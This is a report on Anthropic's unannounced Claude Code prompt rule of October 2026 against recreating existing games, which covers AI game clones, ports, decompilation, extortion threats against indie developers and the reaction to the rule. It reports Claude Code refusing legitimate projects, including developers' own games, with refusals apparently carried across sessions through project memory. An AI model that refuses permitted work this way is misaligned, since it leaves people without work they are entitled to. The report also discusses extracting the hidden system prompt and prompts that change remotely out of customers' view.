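# Anthropic's revised rule on copying video games with Claude Code, November 2026

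## Claude Code, its instructions and the ways a game can be copied

Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A user describes software in ordinary language, and one of Anthropic's Claude models writes, runs and edits the code. Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic instructed the tool not to recreate specific existing video games. Developers complained that it then refused legitimate projects, and Anthropic revised the instruction in early November. Users may now name an existing game to describe what they want. If they ask for an outright copy, Claude Code offers to build an original game in the same genre.

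Much of the trouble in between arose because Anthropic wrote the rule in English, in a text the model receives before the user's messages, and left the model to work out which projects it covered. Press reports grouped together several activities that have little in common technically, from making a game in a familiar style to taking apart someone else's finished program.

### From a request to a playable game

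According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*, the developer defines the goal and reviews the result, and the model carries out the steps in between. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes these steps as a loop in which the model gathers context, takes an action, checks the outcome and starts again. A language model on its own can only produce text, so the program around it, or harness, supplies tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. Each tool's output goes back to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose the next step. One request can set off dozens of steps, and the user can interrupt at any point.

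The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes one such build in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*. He gave Claude a single prompt, typed on a phone, for a 3D browser game about thieving raccoons, and told it to ask no design questions and to save its work often. Claude began with a bare web page, added a copy of Three.js (a free library for 3D graphics) and wrote a script that generated surface textures with an OpenAI image model. It then opened a basic version in a browser, took screenshots at desktop and phone widths, and found that the raccoon was invisible at phone width. Claude fixed that, made a title screen, added a guard dog that tracks the player by smell, and tested again. The tests also showed that an invisible layer on the win screen blocked every tap on the "next night" button. The game worked after seven commits (snapshots of the code saved in Git, a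 version-control system). Willison thought it was an impressive starting point but a mediocre game.

Builds can run for hours. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, for a program that would let people make their own retro 2D games. A single copy of the model produced an application that looked right, but when the engineer pressed play, the characters did not respond to input. The engineer then split the job among three copies. The first expanded the one-sentence request into a plan of 16 features over ten rounds of work, the second wrote the code, and the third clicked through the running program and reported faults. That version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much.

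The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks* describes a submarine game for which the model also generated the 3D objects, textures and music. Someone can therefore make a lookalike of an existing game without using any of the original's files.

### System prompts, training and classifiers

Before the user's first message, Claude Code gives the model instructions from Anthropic, which developers call the system prompt. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), a copy that one blogger captured on 9 December 2025, is in plain English. It opens with the model's role, helping users with software engineering, then lists the security work the model should assist with, such as authorized testing, and the work it should refuse, such as attacks that knock a service offline. A rule about games can be added to a prompt like this as two more sentences. Most users never see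 the system prompt. Zechner (2025) had to intercept the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers to read it, because the conversation logs saved on the user's disk leave it out.

Anthropic put its rule on copying games in Claude Code's system prompt instead of training it into the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, so the effects carry into every product that uses the model. A system prompt is part of the model's input, which Anthropic elsewhere lists as system instructions, tools, outside data and the history of messages. The company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without changing the weights, and the same model running in another program, under another prompt, never receives it. According to 3DM's *Anthropic调整Claude Code指令 限制复刻特定既有游戏* (2026), a report in Chinese, a member of Anthropic's technical staff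 confirmed that the new instruction steers the model through the prompt and does not weaken its ability to code. Claude Opus 5.5, the model in question, still had the skill to rebuild a game after the rule took effect.

A classifier is a separate system that sorts requests or actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code's "auto" mode reviews most of the model's actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. A block takes effect whatever the main model has concluded, whereas a refusal that stems from the system prompt comes from the main model itself. The two can look much alike to users, which made the complaints of late October harder to sort. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, separated the refusals of game projects from developers' encounters with Claude Code's cybersecurity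 safeguards, which had flagged one developer's anti-cheat code.

Claude Code also has permission settings, which are ordinary software. If a user or an employer forbids a command, the program on the user's machine blocks it. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* (2026), an essay for businesses, distinguishes the system prompt, which shapes what the model tries to do, from the permission system, which limits what it can do.

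No such program enforced the game rule. Code that rejects files over ten megabytes applies the same threshold every time, but an English sentence about "a specific existing game" has no exact threshold. The model processes that sentence along with the user's request and any project files it has opened, then produces the continuation that best fits all of them. To do this, it has to determine in each case what counts as specific and what counts as a recreation.

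This looseness also makes the tool useful. *30 posts tagged “game-design”* describes how Willison improved one game by telling Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun", an instruction no compiler could carry out. But loose instructions have side effects. The Anthropic engineer who built the game maker had earlier included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the instructions for a web-design experiment, and the designs began to converge on one visual style, which the engineer had not fully anticipated.

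Anthropic also warns customers in its documentation that Claude treats the instruction files they write as "context, not enforced configuration". Short, concrete instructions work more reliably than long or vague ones, and if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. This advice is about users' own files, but a system prompt is also text that the model interprets, so it probably has the same weaknesses. Claude could treat a request for a farming game with villagers to befriend as a genre game in one session and as *Stardew Valley* under another name in the next.

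### Text from the server and from earlier sessions

Part of the system prompt comes with the program when a user installs it, and another part can come over the network. In May 2026 a user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, took apart version 2.1.150 of Claude Code. The user, matheusmoreira (2026), wrote in *Tell HN* that the program fetched text from Anthropic's servers at startup and kept a copy on disk. Every 60 seconds it also checked "tengu_heron_brook", a feature flag, which is a switch that a company can set remotely. The program added any text it received by either route to the system prompt.

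Anthropic can change a server-side instruction on its own machines, and the new text can reach a running copy of Claude Code within about a minute. The user installs nothing and the version number stays the same. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* points out that sending new text this way does not let Anthropic run code on the user's machine, and that a changed prompt does not by itself get around the permission settings. The essay's concern is oversight, since a business that has approved the tool cannot by default see when the tool's instructions change.

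Anthropic had a more routine use in mind for the flag, at least at first. One of Claude Code's maintainers replied on GitHub, where users file bug reports, that the team sometimes tests changes to the system prompt to measure quality, and named two settings that turn these experiments off. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reproduces a post in which a YouTuber wrote that the game rule arrived under the same flag in October and that no setting could turn it off. The article does not mention the maintainer's two settings, so it does not show whether they would have kept the rule out.

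The model also reads text from the user's own project. Every Claude Code session starts with an empty context, which holds everything the model can take into account. Without help, the model would know nothing of earlier sessions, so two kinds of file carry information forward. Users can write standing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, and Claude keeps its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. The program loads up to the first 200 lines of those notes at the start of each session. Claude can also see recent Git commits and their messages. Developers who run long builds rely heavily on such records. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, a new session picks up the work from a progress file and the Git history.

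A refusal can carry over between sessions in the same way. If Claude concludes that a project copies an existing game and writes that into its notes or a commit message, the next session starts with that conclusion as one of the facts of the project. Something like this may have happened to a developer whose case Constantin reported. Claude kept working on the developer's games after the rule had reportedly arrived, and refused only after the developer asked it to check whether the rule applied to them. From then on, Claude also refused in new sessions on the same code. A commenter on GitHub guessed that the project's memory or Git history now carried the refusal. A simpler explanation is that each new session may have received the rule afresh, but that doesn't explain why Claude had worked for days without objecting.

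### What people mean by cloning a game

Clones, ports and decompilations take different things from the original game, though headlines about the rule used the terms almost interchangeably. Copyright law treats them differently because it broadly protects a game's art and code but not its rules of play.

Borrowing a genre is the loosest form of copying. Willison built a game called Battle Drones with Claude and described it as a real-time strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*, a series in which players gather resources, build bases and attack each other with armies. Battle Drones has its own robots and maps. A player would recognize the genre at once but would not mistake the game for a *Command & Conquer* title.

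Borrowing mechanics, the rules and systems of play, brings a new game closer to a particular existing one. Willison also asked Claude for a two-player game "like" *Pong*, the 1972 table-tennis game, with twists in the graphics and the play. The two phones were to share the state of the match through chirps picked up by their microphones. The bat-and-ball idea comes from *Pong*, and most of the rest is new.

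Rebuilding a specific game with new code is what the first rule called a recreation. In *How I rebuilt a game from my childhood using Claude*, the blogger tgvashworth set out to make a new version of *Robot Battle*, an old game in which players program robots that fight one another. The project took about 98 prompts and 18 commits. The new version could count as either a recreation or a game with borrowed mechanics, because it runs in a browser and has its own programming language, and the blogger had wanted for years to rebuild "something like" the original. 3DM mentions a more literal case, in which a person claimed to have rebuilt the adventure game *Terraria* overnight with Claude Opus 5.5.

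A port makes an existing game run on a platform it was not released for. The game stays the same, including its art, story and characters. Bhutia (2026), in *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games*, gives the example of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, which hobbyists made playable in a web browser.

Decompilation is often the step before a port. A finished game is machine code, which people can hardly read, and decompiling it means working backwards to source code that a programmer can follow and change. For instance, someone with only the finished file of an old console game could recover the routine that controls how high a character jumps, then adapt it to a modern computer. Hobbyists long did this by hand, and a single game could take years. Bhutia writes that AI tools have sharply cut the time and opened the work to people with modest technical skills.

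Modding changes a game the player already has. In one of Bhutia's examples, modders put Nintendo's Mario into the fantasy game *Elden Ring*, but the host game remains in place. Some AI-made projects go further and fuse two games. ArkWeb, which a creator released on GitHub in October 2026, lets the player swing through Batman's Gotham as Spider-Man.

The first rule, as Parreno's article quotes it, does not mention ports, decompilations or mods, though the headline announced a crackdown on the first two. The rule permitted genre games and barred recreations, so whether Claude Code would help a user get an old game running on a new machine depended on whether the model treated a port as a recreation.

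## The spread of AI-made game copies before the rule

People were copying small developers' games with AI tools months before Anthropic wrote its rule. In July, *AI Is Already Generating A Flood Of Indie Game Clones* (Zwiezen, 2026) quoted a developer who said that strangers had used AI to copy her game while she was still making it. "You get this anxiety anytime you post anything," she said. By early October hobbyists were also copying famous commercial games, and much of the press blamed one model. *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche* (Parker, 2026) presented interviews with two industry figures as being about a "Claude Opus–shaped problem". Claude did make some of the best-known copies, but for others it is unclear which model the maker used, or whether AI mattered much.

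### Games that people enjoy playing

Willison (2026) writes in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* that models had been able to make something that looked like a game for quite a while, but the results were seldom fun. He found Claude Opus 5.5 better at 3D modelling, music and, to his surprise, game design. Within a few weeks he had made four games he enjoyed by "vibe coding", which meant prompting the model and never looking at the code.

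The smallest, Tree Appreciator, came from a single prompt. Willison asked for a game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees and told Claude to think hard about making it fun and beautiful. Claude returned a spot-the-difference puzzle in which the player rotates two 3D trees, taps the differences and collects the finished trees in a herbarium. Emberwick, a fantasy role-playing game, took more prompts. The first version was a village where the near wall of a building turns transparent when the player walks in. Willison complained that the land was flat, then asked for a tunnel between two basements and a mountain cave with a sleeping troll. The next version had the cave, with the troll on a bed of straw.

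He made both in Claude's ordinary chat window, where Claude Code's system prompt doesn't apply.

This is one experienced programmer's taste, and Willison says he made no exhaustive study, but several people he met at a conference in late October told him of similar results. He thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could build a game but was worse at making it fun, and he expected OpenAI to catch up by the end of the year.

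All four of Willison's games were his own ideas. The same skills can also be used to recreate an existing game, as a hobbyist who goes by Shikhar showed with a project called Spiderbench. According to the Russian report *Энтузиаст с помощью Opus 5.5 воссоздал игру про Человека-паука прямо в браузере* on PlayGround.ru, Shikhar used Opus 5.5, other generative tools and the Three.js graphics library to rebuild the basic play of a Spider-Man game from scratch, with web-swinging and an open world. In this case, it is known both that Claude did the work and that it wrote new code.

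### What decompilation used to cost

Matching decompilation is the most demanding kind of decompilation. According to a definition quoted by Read Only Memo, a site about old games, the programmer writes source code that compiles to exactly the same binary, or finished program file, as the original. For a Nintendo 64 game, the programmer reads the processor's instructions one function at a time, works out what each function does and rewrites it in the programming language C. The programmer then compiles the new code with the same tools and settings the original developers used and compares the results. If the instructions come out in a different order, or a value sits in a different register (one of the processor's small storage slots), the function doesn't match and the programmer tries again. In a post that Willison quoted in December 2025, the writer adds that a good match should also look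 like code a developer of that era would plausibly have written.

Hobbyists finished *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* this way. The pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, said a game of moderate size usually took years, even with several active contributors.

Some careful hobbyists were using Claude for this work well before the October wave. The Nintendo 64 project that Willison quoted went much faster once its author switched to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes another project, on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually large functions. The author, Claude Code and two human helpers had matched 51% of the game's code, and Claude had found a hidden joke that had gone unnoticed for 25 years.

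Getting a game to run on a new machine can take much less work than a full match. In a static recompilation, software translates the game's machine code into code for another system, and nobody has to understand the code. The result may play well enough, but it is hard to add features to. This difference between methods probably explains why estimates of how long the work used to take vary. The administrator of decomp.dev was describing a full match, which takes years. In *We Might Be Cooked, As These Vibe-Coded Web Browser Ports Of Halo*, Parker (2026) wrote that reconstructing a game's source code took months, and said that Opus 5.5 now did it in record time.

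### Mashups and ports

ArkWeb, a project that puts Spider-Man in Batman's Gotham, was on GitHub by 4 October. Its maker goes by luki-1, according to PlayGround.ru's *Энтузиаст перенес Человека-паука с оригинальной физикой полетов в Batman*. Petryszyn (2026), in *Batman jest już zbędny. Spider-Man nowym obrońcą Gotham*, describes it as an open-source project that joins *Batman: Arkham Knight* to *Marvel's Spider-Man Remastered*. It keeps the web-swinging physics of the original Spider-Man game, so luki-1 probably worked from that game's code or data rather than imitating it from scratch. It is uncertain whether luki-1 used Claude. Bhutia says many makers of such projects did, but does not say that luki-1 did.

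Four days later an account on X called Radiant Optimizer posted a list of commercial games that anyone could play in a browser tab. Parker tried ports of several, including *Halo*, *Skate 3*, *Call of Duty: Black Ops* and *The Simpsons: Hit and Run*, and found some nearly flawless. The *Simpsons* game ran at 240 frames a second, and one of four *Halo* ports had working online servers. Most of the games were from the PlayStation 2 and 3 era. The PlayStation 3 had about 512 megabytes of memory, and Parker's browser was using about 1,200 while he typed, so browsers had been able to run such games for some time.

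Parker calls these ports decompiled and credits Opus 5.5 with the wave as a whole, which is weaker evidence than a maker's own account of a particular port. Radiant Optimizer advertised that players didn't need the game installed, so the ports almost certainly included the original art and sound along with the reconstructed code. Parker expected the publishers' lawyers to get the ports taken down but saw nothing to stop someone from making another set.

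A PC port of the PlayStation game *Bloodborne* went viral in October, and Claude's part in it is much clearer. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* reports that the port's credits named Claude in almost every aspect of the project.

Other ports appeared on Roblox, an online platform where users build games for one another. Thomas Dimson ported the 1996 shooter *Quake* to the platform in four days with the help of Claude Fable, according to PlayGround.ru's *Энтузиаст перенес оригинальный шутер Quake в игровой мир Roblox с помощью ИИ*. *Quake* is an easy case because its developer published the source code in 1999, so a port needs no decompilation.

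Parreno reported that Roblox had removed ports of *Undertale*, *Halo* and *Left 4 Dead* by 30 October. Parreno calls the *Halo* and *Left 4 Dead* ports vibe coded but names no AI tool, so Claude's role is unknown. It is also unclear how the ports were made. Windows Central's *Someone recreated the original Halo in Roblox* describes a rebuilt game, which may or may not be the one Roblox removed. In *People Are Just Straight-Up Porting Games Like Undertale Into Roblox Now*, Valentine (2026) insists that the ports she saw were the whole game, not a remake with Roblox's own assets.

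Copies came back after they were removed. Someone put a working copy of the PlayStation 4's home screen on Roblox, alongside games like *Undertale*. Roblox quickly took it down, but a new version was already out when GamesRadar+ published *A working PS4 dashboard was ported to Roblox alongside games like Undertale*. Valentine was still reporting on such ports in mid-November.

### Clones on Steam

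Unlike the owners of *Halo*, a small developer with a half-finished game has no lawyers and has yet to make its money from the game. Such developers usually hope to sell their games on Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games.

In August 2026 a developer who posts as Nas shared a video of a prototype in which the player searches five million pieces of hay for one needle. It went viral, and within a week Nas had a Steam page for *Needle In A Haystack Simulator*. Other developers then put up pages for their own versions. One released a demo, and another released a full game before Nas could, according to *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?* (zukalous, 2026).

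The copies were soon copied themselves. *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos* (Grayson, 2026) describes one of them, *Needle In A Haystack*, as in effect a handmade copy of Nas's unreleased game. *Devs Behind Needle In A Haystack Clone Complain Their Clone Has Been* (Parker, 2026) reports that its developers accused the makers of *A Game About Needle In A Haystack* of stealing their code, calling it "byte-for-byte identical". Grayson says only that generative AI may have helped, so Claude's role is uncertain.

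If the files are identical, somebody copied them, which doesn't require AI. A model that rebuilds a game writes new code, which would almost never match the original byte for byte. Small developers had also complained about "clean room" clones, which are made without looking at the original code. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports their claim that people were regularly using AI to take their projects this way. In October, the haystack affair became the standard example of AI cloning, although the first copy was made by hand and the most serious accusation was of ordinary theft.

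zukalous, who writes about marketing for independent developers, thought the alarm excessive. A copyist can turn a clone against the original, on this view, only if the game has an art style that isn't distinctive, belongs to a genre that other games have already explored and rests on an idea that has already gone extremely viral. Few games meet all three conditions. But the last of them is something developers badly want. Klepek (2026), in *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries*, points out that a viral clip was one of the few promising ways left for a small game to get noticed, and that developers now feared such a clip would give a stranger enough to build the game first.

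### Threats and cancelled demos

At the start of October, the developer Weasel Pit published an email from someone using the name Zagir Harif. The sender threatened to release a clone of *Iron Pilgrim*, Weasel Pit's unfinished game, on Steam unless Weasel Pit handed over $200 worth of Steam items within 24 hours. Weasel Pit believed the sender had made the clone with AI from footage posted on social media, and refused to pay.

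*AIクローンゲームを先に出すぞと“身代金”要求* (松本, 2026) reports that a gaming site found an old Reddit comment in which Weasel Pit told another developer that it would make a free version of a certain game if the developer sold that game on Steam. The site suspected that the extortion was a publicity stunt. Weasel Pit apologized for the comment but denied inventing the threat, and said that other developers had received similar emails. One of them, Psicodart Games, reported the same demand from the same name over its game *Circusar*, which makes a hoax by Weasel Pit alone less likely.

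In mid-October, a Japanese developer of a strategy role-playing game received a demand for about $200, with a threat to release a clone of the game first if the developer didn't pay (稲川, 2026, *「200ドル相当を払わなければクローンゲームを先に公開する」*). A day later, the developer reported that the threat had worked as advertising. According to いわし (2026), in *ウィッシュリスト前日比+38,400%！AIクローンゲームで脅迫された日本のインディーSRPG開発者がむしろ宣伝になったと報告*, the number of players adding the game to their Steam wishlists had risen by 38,400% from the day before, and the developer added the blackmailer to the credits as an honorary publicist. The new figure was 385 times the previous day's, which suggests that hardly anyone had been adding the game before.

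None of these accounts ties the threats to Claude. A blackmailer doesn't need a finished clone, since the email is free to send and only has to be believable, which it was by October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* mentions a version in which the sender promises to turn a developer's demo into a complete game before the developer can.

Developers responded by showing less of their unreleased games. The publisher Alliance Arts cancelled a public demo of the horror game *Drunken Goddess Reflux* planned for Steam Next Fest, Valve's festival of free demos, and held closed sessions for a limited number of players instead. Digital Sun, the studio behind *Moonlighter*, dropped a public playtest of its next game, *ReVamp*, and moved testing to its own chat server. The studio thought a large public build was too risky months before launch,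 though it also said that small studios find the fans who keep them going by showing games early. In Japan, a co-head of the studio GREENHORN stopped posting twice-weekly progress reports on *Project Solaris* until he could be sure the game would be hard to copy.

Valve offered developers more advice than protection. At an event in Korea, Tom Giardino of Valve's business team said he was hearing of such extortion for the first time. He told developers to keep adding features and personality to their games and not to rely on "a single mechanic that someone can easily copy". GamesRadar+'s *Valve says devs can fight AI clones on Steam* reports that he also asked them to tell Valve about threats and consider going to other authorities, but stressed that Valve did not want to police games or tools. His advice to add features suits a finished game better than a prototype like Nas's, which had little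 besides its one mechanic when the copies began to appear.

### Preservation and the end of decomp.dev's index

Many people who decompile and port games see themselves as rescuing them. New consoles often can't run old games, and Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87% of games from before 2010 are "critically endangered". Readable source code lets fans move a game to current machines, then add widescreen display, smoother motion or modern controls. Archivists use it to recreate code that may be lost, and speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly, search it for useful glitches. Some fans welcomed the new AI tools because they can save more games with them.

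The argument applies unevenly to the October copies. It is strong for a game that no shop sells and no current machine runs, but weak for *Undertale*, which anyone can still buy. Unlike the browser ports, the established projects also ask players to supply their own legally obtained copy of the game, which is one reason VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) calls those projects technically legal.

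People who had done this work by hand were among the sharpest critics. DarioSamo, who led a fan-made PC port of *Banjo-Kazooie*, disowned an AI-assisted port of its sequel, *Banjo-Tooie*, and called the use of AI "a race to the bottom".

On 15 October the administrator of decomp.dev, who goes by Encounter, announced that the site was closing. Encounter had started it in 2024 to bring matching decompilation projects together, with progress bars to keep volunteers motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Koebler describes the site as shutting down, but Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) says that Encounter disabled the public index and kept the records of existing projects.

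The announcement says that recent models, with guidance and human review, speed up decompilation significantly. Koebler's example of such a model is GPT-6 Astra, not Claude. Encounter objected to how people used the models, not to AI itself. Outsiders made their own copies of unfinished open-source projects, which Encounter called "hostile forks", and had AI "finish" them, giving almost nothing back. Others raced to release barely working ports while volunteers were still decompiling the game, or spent heavily on AI just to push a progress bar up. Some projects refused AI for legal or ethical reasons, and Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading.

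Encounter also thought outsiders had mistaken the purpose of decompilation, which was primarily research into how a game's makers had built it, with a port as a welcome extra. Someone can use AI to make a port that runs perfectly without understanding any of the code. Anthropic would soon explain its rule as a way to prevent infringement of other people's games, but the volunteers objected largely to what strangers did with source code the volunteers had chosen to share.

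## The first rule, late October 2026

Anthropic did not announce its instruction telling Claude Code to stop copying games. An X user called chasm made it public on 30 October by posting the text with a screenshot of a Claude Code configuration file. By that evening the post had more than 1.2 million views, according to VPNLab's *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (2026). Chasm wrote in the post that the rule had arrived from Anthropic's servers around 27 October, under the flag "tengu_heron_brook", which users had known about since May.

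The date is approximate. The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, which makes digital versions of board wargames, also gave 27 October in a GitHub complaint that Constantin reported. But the owner filed that complaint on the same day as chasm's post and may have taken the date from the post.

Parreno and at least two other outlets reported the story on 30 October without a statement from Anthropic. In its absence, Parreno linked the rule to a self-check that Anthropic had reportedly announced with cyberattacks in mind.

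Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the rule later that day in a reply to chasm, about ten hours after chasm's post, according to the times encoded in the two posts' ID numbers on X. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) prints the reply in full. It begins, "We added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5". Osmani gave a reason but did not mention a self-check. Osmani also did not repeat the two sentences, so the evidence for their exact wording is chasm's post, which Osmani was answering and did not correct.

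The confirmation took a while to reach the press. On 31 October Tom's Hardware was still treating the rule as an allegation, and on the afternoon of 1 November Constantin wrote that Anthropic had not announced a change. That was true in a narrow sense, since the confirmation was only a reply on X. But Anthropic treated the reply as its public position. Takahashi (2026), in *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*, reported later on 1 November that a company spokesperson had referred the trade publication Game Developer to Osmani's post. On 2 November Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported the rule as fact.

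### The two sentences

The first sentence lists the games Claude should build. It begins "Do build original games, games in a genre" and also includes games from "the user's own designs and assets". The second sentence covers the games Claude should not build.

The rule does not define "original". Given the second sentence, the word seems to mean a game that isn't a rebuilt version of another one. That standard is easy to meet, and Willison's Battle Drones would meet it even though it draws on *Command & Conquer*.

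Many reports passed over the phrase "games in a genre". Games in the same genre share features, so the rule allowed Claude Code to build games that resemble existing ones. VPNLab gives platformers and roguelikes as examples. In a platformer the player runs and jumps between ledges, and in a roguelike the levels are different every time and death usually sends the player back to the start. Hundreds of games fit each description.

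The third kind covers developers who bring their own material, such as a design document, character drawings or recorded music. For them, Claude programs a game that somebody else has already thought up.

The second sentence begins "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". The words "specific" and "existing" narrow the ban considerably, to games that rebuild a particular title. They also make the ban depend on whether Claude recognizes that title. Claude can certainly recognize *Halo*, but it may not recognize an unfinished game that a small developer showed in one clip last week. The rule was therefore likely to protect the owners of famous games more than the developers who had been cancelling their demos.

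The sentence ends "even if it is renamed or called original". A new title doesn't make a copy into a different game, and neither does a user's assurance that the idea is new. Leong's paraphrase adds attempts to disguise a project by "altering metadata", but the rule doesn't mention metadata. The words "or called original" also disadvantage honest developers whose own games happen to resemble well-known ones, because Claude is instructed not to treat the word "original" as decisive.

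The rule opens by telling Claude to build games, so it is not the "blanket category rule against 'games'" that the owner of Conflict Simulations called it, though that may be a fair account of how Claude behaved in the owner's sessions. Tom's Hardware wrote of "sweeping new restrictions" and put reverse-engineering in its headline, but neither sentence of the rule mentions reverse-engineering. Claude may still have refused more than the rule required. If so, a headline about the refusals could be accurate even where one about the rule was not.

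### What the text left to Claude

The first rule did not specify whether users could name an existing game as a reference point, or how many of its features a new game could share before it became a recreation. Takahashi mentions a request for a "match-3 game like Candy Crush", in which the player swaps pieces on a grid to line up three of a kind. The user may want any puzzle game of that type, or may want *Candy Crush* itself, with the same candies and levels.

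The rule also did not mention who owned the original. In explaining it, Osmani wrote of "someone else's specific game" and asked to hear about refusals of "something that's yours", but the instruction that Claude received did not include the words "someone else's".

Suppose a studio wants to rebuild a game it released in 2010. The designs and assets are its own, so under the rule's first sentence Claude should help. But the game is also specific and existing, so under the second sentence Claude should not. Claude might follow either sentence. Osmani's post makes it fairly plain that Anthropic wanted Claude to help, but Claude had to go by the rule, not the post. A contractor rebuilding a client's game is in a worse position, because the first sentence refers only to the user's own designs.

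It is less clear whether the rule covers ports. GamesRadar+ wrote that it should, in theory, stop AI-made ports and recompilations, and listed recent projects based on *Mario Kart Wii*, *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening* and *Banjo-Tooie*. That reading is reasonable because a port gives the player the same game on another machine, but "recreation" suggests making something again, and a port can carry over much of the original's code and art. Someone who ports a game they don't own can't easily rely on the rule's first sentence either.

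A mod fits the rule even less well, because it is neither a new game nor a rebuild of the game it changes. The rule covered clear cases, such as a new platformer or a copy of *Terraria*, but gave Claude very little guidance on the projects in between.

The rule also didn't distinguish between private and commercial use. Both sentences use the verb "build", and neither mentions selling or publishing. The same sentence would have covered the blogger who remade *Robot Battle* out of childhood affection and a stranger racing to put a copy of a small developer's game on Steam. Claude often couldn't have told the two apart from the code alone.

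### Where the rule applied

Osmani named one product, Claude Code, and one model, Opus 5.5. A picture caption in Leong's article describes the "filters" as part of Opus 5.5, but the sentences were in the prompt.

The rule may not have reached everyone at once. On 30 October VPNLab checked one installation of Claude Code, version 2.1.310, and found no value stored for the flag. One installation is weak evidence, but companies often switch on feature flags for some users before others. In May, one of Claude Code's maintainers had described a similar practice for experiments with the system prompt.

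The owner of Conflict Simulations, however, got a reply from Anthropic's support bot that the policy covered all customers without exception. The reply may have referred to the company's usage policy, which does apply to everyone. If so, it is not evidence of who had received the two sentences.

VPNLab disputes chasm's claim that no setting could turn the rule off. VPNLab cites the opt-out from prompt experiments, which the maintainer had mentioned in May, but does not report testing whether the opt-out affected the rule.

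Constantin found no mention of the rule in Anthropic's *Changelog*, the public list of changes to Claude Code. The omission is odd mainly because the list is so thorough. The entry for 27 October, the day the game rule is supposed to have arrived, records that messages about usage now refer to a "5-hour limit" instead of a "session limit". It also records a change to which version of the system prompt Claude Code uses with certain models on other companies' cloud services, so Anthropic did sometimes list changes to the system prompt.

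Anthropic may have left the rule out of the changelog because it did not regard text sent under this flag as something to announce. VPNLab points out that when the program first gained the ability to fetch such text, in May, the changelog entry read only "internal infrastructure improvements". A less likely explanation is that the rule came from a server and belonged to no particular release, since the changelog also covers features of cloud sessions, which can run on Anthropic's own machines.

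A similar change had already caused problems in July. People running Claude Opus 5 found a line in the system prompt telling the model not to start sub-agents (helpers that take on part of a job) unless the user asked for them. The line overrode project settings that required sub-agents. Developers filed several reports on GitHub describing broken automation and hours lost before they traced the cause, and a comment from 29 October indicates that Anthropic had since removed the line. In both cases, users noticed that Claude was behaving differently and had to work out for themselves that its instructions had changed.

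According to the changelog, Claude Code has included the system prompt in the conversation logs on the user's disk since 14 October 2026. Zechner had found it missing from those logs in 2025. After the rule arrived, anyone with a recent version should have been able to read it by opening the right log file, though few people would think to look there to find out why a game project had stalled.

### The reason Anthropic gave

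Osmani explained that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". IP is intellectual property, which includes copyrights, trademarks and patents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists Claude Code among the products it covers. Under a heading about illegal activity, it forbids using them to "Infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party". The same short list forbids drug dealing and human trafficking, and doesn't mention games, clones or ports.

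Anthropic had published a new version of the policy on 8 October, but it took effect only on 12 November, so the older version was still in force when the rule was introduced. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. Its opening overview lists subjects such as influence operations, weapons, surveillance and health advice, but not intellectual property. The older version therefore probably banned infringement too, in which case the two sentences applied an existing policy in a new place.

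They did not enforce it exactly. Whether someone has infringed a right depends on who owns what and who has given permission, while the game rule depended on whether one game was a recreation of another. A studio that rebuilds its own game infringes nobody's rights but may still break the rule. A new platformer starring Nintendo's Mario could count as a game in a genre, yet using the character without permission could still break the usage policy. Anthropic may have chosen resemblance as the test because Claude can at least try to judge it from a request and some project files, which seldom contain a license agreement.

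A refusal also didn't mean that the user had done anything wrong. The policy says that Anthropic's real-time safeguards can block something even when the user hasn't violated the policy. That statement is about safeguards in general, but it applies equally to two sentences in a prompt. Users can apply for looser safeguards for some kinds of sensitive work through verification programs, but the two that the policy names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A game developer with a contract to show would not belong in either.

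In the press, Takahashi suggested that Anthropic might also want to reduce its exposure to copyright claims, and Parreno assumed that other AI companies would follow to avoid lawsuits. Osmani's post does not mention legal risk to Anthropic. Anthropic could have had both motives, since helping fewer people infringe copyright also gives rights holders less reason to sue it.

Osmani wrote that original games, genre games and games built from a user's own material were "meant to keep working", and that Anthropic would keep adjusting the rule to find the right balance. Developers whose own work Claude had refused could send the case directly to Osmani, the only route of appeal in the post.

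## What developers complained about

Developers complained about the first rule on X and in Claude Code's public issue tracker on GitHub. On 31 October Tom's Hardware reported that many game developers said Claude Code had refused requests on their own projects. Constantin read the GitHub issues for a report the next day. Leong called legitimate developers "furious".

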